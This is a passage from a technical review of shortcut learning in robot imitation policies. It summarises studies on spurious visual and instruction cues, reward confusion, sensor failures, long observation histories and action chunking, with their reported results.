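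It is less clear how much the timing matters. The published algorithm averages ρ over each training batch. If the 128 examples in a batch come from all over the demonstrations, that average will vary little, and GAP will mostly slow learning from proprioception by about the same amount in every batch. GAP also has to be turned off early enough in training. Applying it for 90 of the 100 epochs instead of 50 reduced success on the assembly task from 94% to 72%, slightly below the 75% of ordinary training.

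### Instructions that the scene makes redundant

Robot demonstrators often repeat one task many times in one scene. If a bottle on the table always means "pick up the bottle", the image already reveals the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this with v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains once the image v is known. When each scene has only one task, this uncertainty is zero, so the instruction adds no information about the action.

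*APT* (2026) derives a bound on the training loss from the same inequality. If H(ℓ | v) is at most ε, the best policy that ignores the instruction has a loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses it. Suppose a scene comes with one task in 99% of episodes and another in the remaining 1%. The uncertainty about the task is then about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if both tasks were equally common. Ignoring the instruction raises the average loss by at most 0.08 bits, yet the policy will almost always do the wrong thing when someone asks for the rarer task. *APT* also claims that gradient descent will take this shortcut, but bases that claim on the greater simplicity of a vision-only policy rather than on the bound.

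Lian and colleagues measured how much instructions contribute by training models with and without them. The table gives success rates on three collections of simulated tasks: RoboCasa (kitchen), LIBERO (tabletop) and SimplerEnv, whose scenes look different from the real-robot recordings used for training.

| Test | Without instructions (%) | With instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6 | 47.8 |
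| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |
| SimplerEnv | Near 0 | 55.2 |

LIBERO Goal uses the same arrangement of objects for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. In the other LIBERO collections, each scene has one task, and a model that never sees an instruction scores nearly as high as one that does. A high score on those collections is therefore poor evidence that a robot follows instructions.

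The models without instructions were trained separately, so the experiments do not show that a model given instructions will ignore them. On LIBERO Goal, the full model evidently used its instructions. The SimplerEnv result is also hard to interpret, because a model without instructions must handle unfamiliar images without being told the task.

*LangForce* adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model for choosing actions that reveal more about the instruction than the image does. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, with 2.3 points of the gain coming from a change in architecture alone. In trials with a real arm and a block of a colour absent from training, successes rose from 2 to 9 out of 30. Lian and colleagues regard collecting more ambiguous scenes as the more fundamental solution.

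### Scrubbing the visual cue

Swapping the cues that accompany instructions shows directly whether a model ignores the instructions. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (October 2026) trained several vision-language-action models on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. They then paired each instruction with the other task's camera angle. One of the models, π0, attempted the task that matched the camera angle in 99% of these trials and never completed the instructed task.

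Their method, task scrubbing, attaches a small classifier to the visual features during training. The classifier tries to identify the task from these features alone, and the training loss becomes

L = L_action + w · L_task,

where L_task is the classifier's error. On the way back to the visual encoder, the gradient of L_task changes sign. The classifier therefore learns to recognise the task while the encoder learns to make it harder to recognise. In the table, each cell gives the percentage before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

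| Model | Success with swapped cameras | Attempts at the camera's task | Success with original cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

Scrubbing does not delete the cue, since a simple classifier could still identify the task from the visual features after training. Gerigk and colleagues propose that the features kept changing during training, which made them a less reliable guide to the task than the instruction, which stayed the same. SmolVLA also improved greatly even though it had never attempted the task indicated by the camera image, so the method must help with more than this shortcut.

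In an experiment with a real two-armed robot, the cup's colour and a towel in the background both indicated which way to move the cup. Scrubbing raised the success rate when the cues were swapped, from 47.5% to 92.5% for SmolVLA and from 0% to 100% for the version with the older backbone. These results come from one training run per condition.

The method has practical limits. One of the three π0.5 runs still followed the camera about 90% of the time. The researchers chose the weight w for each model partly by how often the model succeeded with swapped cues, which someone who didn't know the shortcut could not measure. They tested only pairs of tasks.

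The untreated models differed widely even though they had the same training data. Replacing SmolVLA's pretrained vision-language backbone alone changed how often it followed the camera. Redundant data make a shortcut available, but the architecture and earlier training influence whether a model uses it.

### When the instruction is the shortcut

An instruction can also mislead a policy. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied six vision-language-action models on five LIBERO tasks in which each requested object had always been in the same place. When they swapped the requested object with another, five models almost always closed the gripper at the old location. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

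A model could return to the old location because of the scene or because of the object's name. To separate these explanations, the researchers kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went where the scene's original task would have taken them. The models π0 and π0-FAST, and usually π0.5, used the instruction as a label for a location and went where the newly requested object had been in training, even though it was now somewhere else.

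In π0.5, the instruction influences the action by two routes. It helps the visual part of the network find the named object, and it also goes directly to the part that generates actions. Under a stricter count of successful reaches, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the visual route reduced this to 0, but the direct route was harmful, and blocking it increased successful reaches to 64. The direct route was hardly needed when the objects were in their original places, since the model reached them in 199 of 200 trials without it.

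Zhang and colleagues therefore strengthened the visual route and suppressed the direct one as the model generated actions, without retraining the model. On a larger set of tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

Together, the two studies show that π0 can take different shortcuts. It followed the camera angle when each of two tasks had its own view in the fine-tuning data, and it followed the instruction when each object had its own place. The input that misleads a model therefore depends on its fine-tuning data as well as its design.

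### How pooled robot data tie tasks to scenes

Large collections of robot data contain many such pairings. Open X-Embodiment holds more than a million episodes from separately collected sub-datasets. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of these sub-datasets and found that their images and instructions varied far less than those in ordinary vision and vision-language datasets. The images from different sub-datasets also formed clusters with little overlap. Of 182,158 tasks in the collection, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

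A scene can reveal which sub-dataset an episode came from, and therefore which task is likely. In a simulated scene, the researchers told three generalist policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in a different sub-dataset.

The formal argument uses two sub-datasets of equal size. Let u be the task and v the viewpoint, and suppose that they are independent within each sub-dataset. The strength of their link in the pooled data is the normalised mutual information, 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)), which runs from 0 for no link to 1 when each determines the other. If the sub-datasets share no tasks or viewpoints, it equals

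4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two sub-datasets, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With five equally common tasks and five equally common viewpoints in each, C is about 9.3 and the value falls to 0.30.

In this example, the viewpoint still identifies an episode's sub-dataset despite the variety, because each viewpoint belongs to only one sub-dataset. But it now narrows the task to five possibilities instead of one, so the policy needs another input to choose among them.

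For sub-datasets that overlap, Xing and colleagues give an upper bound:

1 − C / (C + 4 − K).

Here K measures how much of the data has tasks and viewpoints that appear in both sub-datasets. It ranges from 0 with no overlap to 4 with complete overlap, where the bound is zero. But as stated, the bound ignores how often the shared values occur. Suppose the first sub-dataset has task A in 90% of its episodes and, independently, camera 1 in 90%, while the second has task B and camera 2 at the same rates. Every task and camera appears in both, so K is 4, but the camera still matches the task in 82% of the pooled episodes. Overlap removes the correlation between task and viewpoint only if the shared tasks or the shared viewpoints also occur in similar proportions in both sub-datasets.

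The researchers tested the argument in LIBERO with π0 and MiniVLA, which received instructions, and Diffusion Policy, which did not. Each training set combined two groups of object positions, each filmed from its own range of viewpoints, and the tests swapped the ranges. More varied viewpoints within each group, or a smaller gap between the groups, made all three models rely less on the viewpoint. As the data improved, the models first stopped attempting the wrong task and only later began to complete the right one. More varied object positions helped π0 and MiniVLA but not Diffusion Policy.

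Variety in the training data can also do harm when it is tied to the task. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoints, MiniVLA's success in the swapped tests fell to zero. Real datasets contain similar correlations by accident. In one laboratory's recordings, the background changed over time because people were moving about, and the tasks changed along with it.

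*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the swapped-viewpoint test with a newer model. The ordinary version never completed the requested task and scored 0.73 for reliance on the viewpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training it to predict features of the upcoming scene that stay the same across viewpoints raised its success rate to 0.58 and lowered its reliance score to 0.05.

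In an experiment with a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues used artificial images of each scene from the other camera's position as an easier alternative to demonstrations of a third object. The images lowered reliance on the viewpoint from 0.6 to 0.15 and raised success on the swapped pairings from 0.2 to 0.55, a smaller improvement than the new demonstrations gave.

### Rewarding still water

A redundant input can also corrupt a reward learned from people's preferences. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built gridworlds in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and becomes calm when the agent stops. In episodes where the agent walks straight to the goal and stays there, calm water coincides with being at the goal.

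A reward model learns from comparisons between pairs of recorded episodes. If r is its estimated reward at each step, the probability that a person prefers episode 1 to episode 2 is

exp(Σr₁) / (exp(Σr₁) + exp(Σr₂)).

A reward for calm water can rank successful episodes just as well as a reward for reaching the goal does. Few recordings contradict the calm-water reward, because the experiments limited low-return episodes to at most 10% of the total to imitate settings where failures have serious consequences. If the learned reward favours calm water, a new agent trained on it can collect reward by standing still anywhere.

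A cloned policy's shortcut may stay hidden until somebody moves a camera. Here the environment doesn't change, but reinforcement learning itself leads the agent to situations where calm water and the goal no longer coincide, because those situations now earn a high reward.

With 300 comparisons, agents trained on an ordinary reward model had an average true return of 12.9 in the empty gridworld and 8.7 in one with lava. The results varied greatly between runs because some reward models had learned the wrong goal. A method in which people ranked the most informative episodes raised the averages to 18.1 and 17.7 with the same number of comparisons. The statistical support is modest, with five runs per task and p-values of 0.10 and 0.08. Ordinary training improved slowly with more data. It still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons and needed 1,500 to match the new method's consistency.

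### When redundancy protects the agent

If two inputs carry the same information, having both should help when one fails. Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues tested this in *When Sensors Fail* (2026), using PPO on four simulated robots. Sensors failed individually and in groups, and the stated failure and recovery rates imply that each sensor worked about 61% of the time. When a reading failed, the policy received a zero in its place and a separate flag that marked it as missing. The agents were trained and tested under the same kind of failure.

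The history contained the redundant information, since recent readings help fill in a missing one. A transformer that received recent observations had the highest median return on all four robots. A network without memory lost the most on average, especially on Hopper and Walker2d, and most recurrent networks were not much better. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest that attention lets a transformer look up whichever past readings are available, while a recurrent network has to carry everything forward through the gaps.

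When every sensor worked, past observations were mostly redundant. They did not reliably improve returns, and the network without memory often did best. Past observations became valuable because training included sensor failures, which forced the policy to learn to use them.

The researchers also bound the expected loss of future reward when a policy receives incomplete readings:

expected loss ≤ (L_Q · L_π / (1 − γ)) · Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) · hᵢ.

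For each sensor i, pᵢ is the share of time it works and hᵢ is the typical size of its reading. L_π is how strongly the policy's actions respond to a change in its inputs, L_Q is how strongly future reward responds to a change in action, and γ is the discount on later rewards. A policy that reacts sharply to one sensor has a large L_π, so its guarantee is weak if that sensor fails often.

Training with missing inputs does not teach a policy what to do when its inputs conflict. In the earlier example, the arm computes w₁·u + w₂·v from the target's position u and the lamp's position v, which always agree in training. Suppose each signal is sometimes missing, a flag marks when it is, and the policy can use different weights in each case. It then learns w₁ = 1 when only the target is visible and w₂ = 1 when only the lamp is. When both are visible, any weights that sum to 1 fit the data, so moving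 the lamp can still mislead the arm. The table extends this reasoning to a policy that fits its training data exactly.

| Training data | If one input later goes missing | If the inputs later disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs always present and in agreement | Fails if it relied on the missing input | Depends on which input was easier to learn |
| Each input sometimes missing, with a flag | Uses the other input | Still undetermined |
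| Inputs sometimes disagree, and one is always right | Fails if the reliable input is missing | Follows the reliable input |

Randomly hiding one input can still help a policy learn to use another that it would otherwise neglect. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, randomly hiding proprioception raised average success in simulation from 62.8% to 73.3%, because the policy had to rely on the visual encoder alone during the hidden steps. Random hiding also gave the best result of any method on a task where the arm pushes an object to a point hidden behind a wall.

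The type of failure also matters. A sensor that stops reporting can trigger a flag, but one stuck at a plausible value cannot. The policy then receives two conflicting readings, as π0 did when Zhao and colleagues lowered the table, and training with missing readings does not teach it which one to trust.

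## Whether longer histories still harm current robot policies

Most robot policies still receive only the current image or the last two, because researchers have repeatedly found that a longer history lowers success. The copycat experiments explained this for policies that output a single best guess at the next action. Most current policies instead generate action chunks by diffusion or flow matching, and between May 2025 and October 2026 several groups tested whether longer histories still harm them. Their results range from near-total failure to a clear benefit.

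Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved in *DSSP* that the lowest diffusion loss a policy can reach with the history h is never higher than with the current observation o alone, and is strictly lower whenever the history is not redundant, that is, when I(a; h | o) > 0. But this loss is averaged over the demonstrator's histories, so the proof doesn't cover how the policy acts when the history comes from its own actions.

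### Predicting past actions as well as future ones

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, first checked whether diffusion policies still copy past actions. They used a version of Wen and colleagues' predictability test that takes only the last action as input, and divided the prediction error on demonstrations by the error on the policy's rollouts. A ratio above 1 indicates copying. On three simulated tasks, policies that output a single best guess had ratios above 1, while diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1.

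Torne and colleagues concluded that diffusion policies make too little use of their past actions. The ratio alone can't establish this, because a policy that jitters between several reasonable movements would also be hard to predict. But it is good evidence that these policies were not failing by repeating their past actions.

Their remedy, past-token prediction, changes what the policy has to output. An ordinary policy reads the observations from step t − k to step t and predicts the actions from step t onwards. With past-token prediction, it also outputs the actions that led up to the present:

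(â_{t−k}, …, â_{t+h}) = π(o_{t−k}, …, o_t).

The training loss compares this whole sequence with the demonstration. The past actions are not among the inputs, so the network must infer them from the observations and carry that information through to its output. Older remedies for copying instead aimed to remove information about past actions.

The extra output is also useful at run time. The policy samples several candidate sequences, and the robot compares the past actions in each, â_τ, with the actions it actually executed, a_τ. It picks the candidate with the smallest Σ(â_τ − a_τ)² over the past steps and executes that candidate's future actions.

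Training on long image sequences takes a lot of computation. Torne and colleagues trained the image encoder with a short history, froze it, stored its output for every frame, and trained the rest of the policy on 16-step histories. This method matched the performance of ordinary training in a fifth of the time.

On two new simulated tasks that require memory, policies without past-token prediction succeeded less than 30% of the time, with or without a history, while policies with it almost always succeeded. On four real tasks, such as transferring exactly two scoops or swapping one mug for another, the method averaged 70% success. Policies without a history averaged 15%, and those with a plain history scored close to zero on three of the four tasks. The plain-history policies mostly failed at grasping and placing objects, which forgetting doesn't obviously explain. Choosing among five candidates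 instead of taking the first added only about 5%.

### Losing count of a password

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a policy keeps track of its own progress. In one of its simulated tasks, a robot enters the password 1112134 on a grid of nine buttons whose positions change in every episode. The policy must remember more than the last digit it entered, because the digit after a 1 can be 1, 2 or 3. The score is the percentage of digits entered in the right place in the password.

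A diffusion policy with a plain history scored 55.5%. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the number of buttons pressed so far from the policy's internal features. For a policy trained to predict chunks of 10 actions, the classifier's error was 7.2 times as high on the policy's own rollouts as on expert trajectories, and for one trained on chunks of 50, it was 2.9 times as high.

Shorter chunks also lowered the score sharply, but they had little effect on a comparison policy that received the true count. Chunk length therefore seems to matter mainly for how the policy uses its history. A policy trained on chunks of 50 actions that executed only the first 10 still did much better than one trained on chunks of 10, so part of the benefit comes from what the network learns during training.

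The most informative experiment added a loss that rewarded the correct count, which should help if the policy's problem was a poor summary of the past. With this loss, the network counted more accurately on held-out expert trajectories. On rollouts, however, its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, barely better than guessing among the seven possible counts, and the policy's score fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. The network had evidently learned to infer the count from features of the demonstrator's histories that were missing or misleading in its own.

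Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the main problem is coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations contain only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose a robot tries to scoop sugar six times, and each try either succeeds or misses. There are 64 possible records but only seven possible totals of successful scoops, and the right next action depends only on the total. If the demonstrator rarely misses, most of the 64 records never appear in training, and a policy that reads the whole record has to guess what to do when it encounters one of them.

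### Keyframes chosen by a vision-language model

Their method, Big Picture Policies, shortens the history the policy receives instead of changing the loss. The policy receives the current observation and a few keyframes, past images of important events. Once a second, a general-purpose vision-language model compares the latest wrist-camera image with the previous one and answers a question such as whether the robot has just picked up a mug. The first frame in each run of "yes" answers becomes a keyframe. The model takes three to five seconds to answer, so during training the policy does not receive keyframes from the last three seconds.

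The table shows results on a real two-armed robot. The first three rows give success rates, and the last gives the average share of the puzzle completed.

| Task | Current observation (%) | Plain history (%) | Past-token prediction (%) | Keyframes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find keys hidden in one of six drawers | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Transfer two handfuls of marshmallows, then press a button | 40.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 |
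| Swap mugs in a coffee machine | 0.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Sort a stack of three pieces and rebuild it | 6.5 | 21.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

The plain-history policies dropped objects, stalled after opening drawers and sometimes made the motion of releasing marshmallows with an empty gripper. On the puzzle, keyframes had little advantage over past-token prediction, and each method completed the whole task in 2 of 18 trials.

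Past-token prediction helped with the mugs and the puzzle but not with the other two tasks. Sobol Mark and colleagues suggest it works only when past actions reveal how far the task has progressed. A robot arm withdraws from a drawer in much the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed, so reconstructing that movement does not tell the policy which happened.

The table leaves out the manual work that keyframes require. For each task, somebody has to decide which events matter and write a question that detects them. The other methods had no such help, so the comparison partly measures the value of knowing in advance what to remember. For the mugs, the researchers also tried simply adding the first image of each episode, which shows which mug started in the machine. This policy succeeded 70% of the time. The vision-language model also sometimes mistook an empty-handed release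 for a successful handful, and the robot then pressed the button too early.

More data could replace the help from keyframes on at least one task. The main comparison used 200 of the 900 mug demonstrations. As the researchers added more, the plain-history policy first got worse but eventually matched the keyframe policy. This supports the coverage explanation and means that more data could overcome the plain-history policy's failures at 200 demonstrations.

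### Data, task and architecture

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues at MIT studied this dependence on data more systematically in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), training nearly 200 diffusion policies. A short history is enough for three of their simulated tasks: lifting an object, placing a square piece on a peg and pushing a T-shaped block into position. Two others require memory because the robot moves a block from one side of the table to the centre, retreats, and must then return the block to the side it came from. The robot pushes the block in one version and grasps it in the other.

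On the lifting task, longer histories did no harm with any amount of data. On the peg and T-block tasks, they lowered success with the smallest datasets (50 and 80 demonstrations), but the gap shrank as data increased. The return task requires memory, yet in its pushing version long histories did worse than short ones with 24 demonstrations and better only with 48 or 96. In the grasping version, policies worked reasonably well with only 12 demonstrations.

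Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to how much error the movements tolerate. In the grasping task, the long-history policies gripped the brick more than a centimetre off-centre on average and still succeeded. Pushing tolerates less error, because a small mistake turns the block and makes the next push harder.

To separate memory from movement, they measured how often the robot returned the block to either side, and what share of those returns went to the correct side:

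success = P(returned to either side) × P(correct side | returned to either side).

The second factor was high for long-history policies at every dataset size. They failed mostly because they could not handle the block. The measure excludes rollouts in which the policy lost track of the task and never returned the block. But the plain-history policies in both Torne and Sobol Mark also failed at basic grasping and placing, so the results of the three studies are consistent. The password task may be an exception because it requires counting to seven, whereas the return task requires remembering only one of two sides.

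The network's design mattered too. One common design, FiLM, joins the observations from all time steps into one long vector, which scales and shifts the signals inside the network that refines the actions. Another, cross-attention, keeps a separate vector for each time step and lets the network look up the relevant ones. The two worked about equally well with short histories, but cross-attention worked better with long histories and little data.

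A third design, a diffusion transformer of the kind Torne and colleagues had used, failed in many cases, even at a larger size. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these failures could explain the earlier criticism of plain histories. They can't be the whole explanation, because Sobol Mark and colleagues also used a diffusion transformer, and their plain-history policies worked tolerably in simulation.

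Two groups got conflicting results on the marshmallow task. Sobol Mark and colleagues' plain-history policy succeeded in 25% of trials after training on 250 demonstrations. The MIT group adapted the task to their own robot and achieved high success with a plain history and 100 demonstrations, using any of the three designs. The robots, surroundings and histories all differed. The first policy received four past frames spaced three seconds apart, while the MIT policies received 92 consecutive ones. Nobody has yet tested which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

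Each MIT result comes from a single training run. In simulation, the researchers tested several saved versions of each policy in rollouts and reported the best, which is rarely practical on a real robot. Choosing by rollout matters because validation loss predicted success poorly. In one set of runs on the peg task, longer histories lowered both training and validation loss but also lowered the success rate.

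### Training with several history lengths

For small datasets, Agarwal and colleagues propose variable-history training. At each training step, the method draws a history length m and gives the policy only the last m observations. The version that worked best with little data starts with the shortest length and gradually admits longer ones until halfway through training. After that, it uses the full length 80% of the time and a random shorter length otherwise. The policy has to act well from recent observations alone, so it is less able to depend on accidental details of the distant past. Randomly hiding a robot's joint readings, as in the experiments on proprioception, works similarly.

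With the smallest datasets, this method made long-history policies as successful as the best short-history ones, and between 1.25 and 2 times as successful as the best plain long-history ones. Matching short-history policies is a modest standard on the return task, because a policy with no memory can guess the correct side about half the time. With more data, the method did not hurt performance.

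Agarwal and colleagues also re-examined past-token prediction. All of their plain-history policies predicted past actions, as the original diffusion-policy software already does, yet some still got worse as the history grew. When they tested that prediction separately, its benefit was small and inconsistent. Freezing the image encoder, which Torne and colleagues had presented only as a way to save time, contributed to success on most tasks. Choosing among candidates at run time made no significant difference. On the peg task, 176 of 200 trials succeeded with it and 175 without, and on the T-block task, 190 and 188 did.

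Sobol Mark and colleagues, by contrast, found that freezing the encoder lowered the score on the password task from 55.5% to 43.5%. The exception in the MIT experiments was the pushing version of the return task, which also requires memory. Training an encoder on short histories does little to make it preserve details that matter only later, so freezing it may help when recent frames are enough and hurt when they are not. But Torne and colleagues' memory tasks don't fit this pattern, since their policies did very well with a frozen encoder.

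### Endless data from narrow demonstrations

*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, October 2026) tested whether unlimited data would solve the problem, as it should if a shortage of data were the only cause. The tests used OCBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with scripted demonstrators. The simulator produces up to 200,000 steps per second, so a policy can train on a continuous stream of new episodes without overfitting to a fixed set.

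The scripts imitate certain features of human demonstrations. Before each episode, a script chooses a plan, including waypoints, speed and strategy, and then follows a smooth path. The policy does not receive this plan. The plans vary widely between episodes, and the script sometimes makes a mistake and recovers, but it adds no random noise to the path.

Policies given a history fitted this stream better than policies without one, with lower training loss and smaller error in the predicted actions, but they could still be less successful in rollouts. Most of the experiments used exact positions instead of images, so a weak image encoder is an unlikely cause.

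This is compatible with the MIT result that more data reduces the harm if we distinguish the number of demonstrations from the range of situations they contain. If a certain kind of history never occurs in the process that generates the demonstrations, collecting more of them won't add any examples of it. Spencer and colleagues call this the hard regime, where the coverage ratio C is infinite. A few dozen more human demonstrations may contain new kinds of hesitation and correction, but more demonstrations from one script will contain only behavior that the script can produce.

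A policy that reads a longer history is more likely to receive an input containing a state unlike any in the demonstrations. If each state the policy visits has a 99% chance of resembling one from the demonstrations, a policy that reads only the current state receives a familiar input 99% of the time. If unfamiliar states occurred independently, a policy that reads 25 states would receive a completely familiar input 78% of the time (0.99²⁵), and one that reads 80 states 45% of the time. Real deviations tend to occur together, which raises these figures, but a sequence of individually familiar states can be unfamiliar as a whole, which lowers them.

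Park and Levine mention this larger input space and copying as possible causes but do not decide between them. OCBench has a setting that controls how widely the demonstrations spread, so researchers could test the coverage explanation by increasing that spread and leaving everything else unchanged.

### The same information on a different scale

Another OCBench experiment shows that even unlimited data can leave much of a policy's behaviour undetermined. Park and Levine standardised all the inputs to the same range and then multiplied the position coordinates by 0.1 or by 10. The inputs contained the same information under both scalings, and the training and validation errors were almost identical, but success in rollouts differed substantially.

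The scale of the inputs had a similar effect in the lamp example. Park and Levine also compared each policy's actions with the script's choices in the states the policy itself reached. The error in those states predicted success better than the validation error did. The experiment did not involve history, so it does not explain why history does harm.

### What action chunks contribute

Predicting longer chunks made the password policy better at using its history, but chunks also help policies that have no history. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) investigated the reasons in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*

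One reason is that human demonstrators pause. In a task that involves opening a drawer, the demonstrators reached the handle, stopped for several steps, and then pulled. The view hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that chooses one action at a time from the current image can't tell how long it has waited. It learns to either wait or pull, each with some probability. A policy that predicts a chunk of actions can plan the rest of the pause and the pull together.

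Lazzati and colleagues found that a delayed policy can do this too. It chooses one action at every step, but from an observation that is d steps old:

a_t ~ π(· | o_{t−d}).

During the pause, an old enough image still shows the arm approaching the handle, so the policy can tell how long ago the arm arrived. Older observations also come from earlier in the rollout, when the policy has had less time to drift from the demonstrated path.

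The researchers proved a version of the second point for environments that respond smoothly and predictably to actions. If the policy's imitation error is ε and the episode lasts H steps, the loss of reward can grow as fast as 2^H·ε when the policy uses the current state. With a delay or a chunk of k steps, the loss grows no faster than (k + 1)^(H/k)·ε, up to a constant, if the policy predicts the demonstrator accurately over the whole chunk. For H = 100 and k = 10, the factor multiplying ε is about 10³⁰ in the first case and about 3 × 10¹⁰ in the second. Neither is a realistic prediction for a robot, but a delay improves the bound as much as a chunk does.

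The table gives success rates on 90 of the LIBERO tasks, known as LIBERO-90, and on four tasks from another simulated benchmark, Robomimic.

| Tasks | Current observation (%) | Action chunks (%) | Fixed delay (%) | Random delay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
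| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay was enough on LIBERO-90 but not on Robomimic. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit ensembling. A network that predicts chunks of k actions learns to predict each action from k different observations, ranging from the current one to one k − 1 steps old. As the robot carries out a chunk, it uses each of these k predictors in turn, so it depends less on the errors of any one of them. To test this, they took a policy trained on chunks and randomized the delay at every step, which recovered most of the performance lost with the fixed delay.

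A delayed policy still reads only one observation, so it gets information about the past without a larger input. Lazzati and colleagues report, though only in passing, that policies with a full history typically perform very poorly. Like Sobol Mark and colleagues, they attribute this to the exponential growth in possible inputs. LIBERO also has just 50 demonstrations per task, about the number at which the MIT group found the most harm.

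### When a longer history replaces a long chunk

The drawback of executing a long chunk is that the robot does not react to new observations until the chunk ends. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) argues that robots need long chunks mainly because their policies lack a history. Policies with two frames of history that learned from human demonstrators did best when they executed several actions before observing again. When the demonstrators' actions depended only on what the policy could observe, observing after every action worked best on all four simulated tasks. On one of these tasks, adding pauses and hidden plans to the demonstrations restored the advantage of longer execution.

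Longer histories had a similar effect. When trained on 200 human demonstrations of attaching a leg to a table, policies with two frames did best executing six actions at a time, while policies with 16 or 20 frames did best executing one or two. When trained on 1,000 scripted demonstrations that contained pauses and hidden plans, the best long-history policy succeeded in 93.2% of trials, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. With only 200 of these scripted demonstrations, long-history policies that took a new observation every few steps still did poorly.

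Two delicate tasks with real robots gave similar results, though with only 20 trials per setting. With two frames, the best policy executed eight actions at a time. It dispensed a single pill in 75% of trials and slid a slip of paper into a small bag in 80%. With eight frames and two actions at a time, the rates were 90% and 85%. With 12 frames, the best result on each task was 75%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that history beyond the useful length only makes the policy harder to train.

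These results seem to conflict with a finding by Lazzati and colleagues. On LIBERO-90, the benefit of chunks had little correlation with how well the current observation predicted the demonstrator's actions, and chunks sometimes helped a great deal even when it predicted them well. The amount of data may explain the conflict. With only 100 demonstrations, Zeng and colleagues' policies benefited from executing several actions at a time even when the demonstrator had no hidden plan, but this benefit largely disappeared with 200 or more. Park and Levine also found that removing hidden plans from the demonstrations narrowed the gap between chunks and single actions but did not close it. Chunks evidently compensate for accumulated errors as well as for missing history.

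Zeng and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with OCBench, where a history could lower success even with unlimited data. Their policies predicted 15 actions even when the robot executed only one, whereas OCBench's single-step policy with a history learned to predict only the next action. The password experiments suggest that this difference matters, because a policy trained on longer chunks kept much better track of its own progress. On some tasks, Zeng and colleagues also gave their policies a separate encoder for older frames and randomly hid the output of the encoder for recent ones, which made the older frames harder to ignore.

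### What the studies agree on

In both the MIT experiments and OCBench, adding a history could reduce the success rate even when it lowered the loss on demonstrations. None of these groups treats a lower loss as proof that a history helps. Claims about memory therefore need to be tested in rollouts, preferably with several history lengths and dataset sizes, because a comparison at a single setting can make a history look either helpful or harmful.

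The studies also agree that history makes a policy harder to train, and most attribute this partly to the larger range of possible inputs. How well the training data covers those inputs explains more of the results than copying does. It explains why additional mug demonstrations eventually made the plain-history policy work, why training directly on the count backfired, and why removing irrelevant frames helps. Copying may still contribute in some cases, and the OCBench result has no settled explanation.

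Longer histories do not always harm robot policies. Policies with long histories have matched or beaten short-history ones on several tasks when trained with roughly 50 to 200 varied demonstrations, a suitable network and chunk prediction. With less data, it is safer to vary the history length during training or to give the policy only the few past frames that the task requires.

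## Detecting a shortcut

A shortcut and the intended rule differ only when the correlation fails, which happens rarely or never in held-out demonstrations. If two rules disagree on a share δ of the demonstrated steps, their held-out error rates can differ by at most δ. With δ = 0.1% and 2,000 independent held-out steps, only about two steps would distinguish the rules, and there is a 14% chance (0.999²⁰⁰⁰) that none would. In the lamp example, δ was zero, so no amount of held-out data would have revealed the shortcut.

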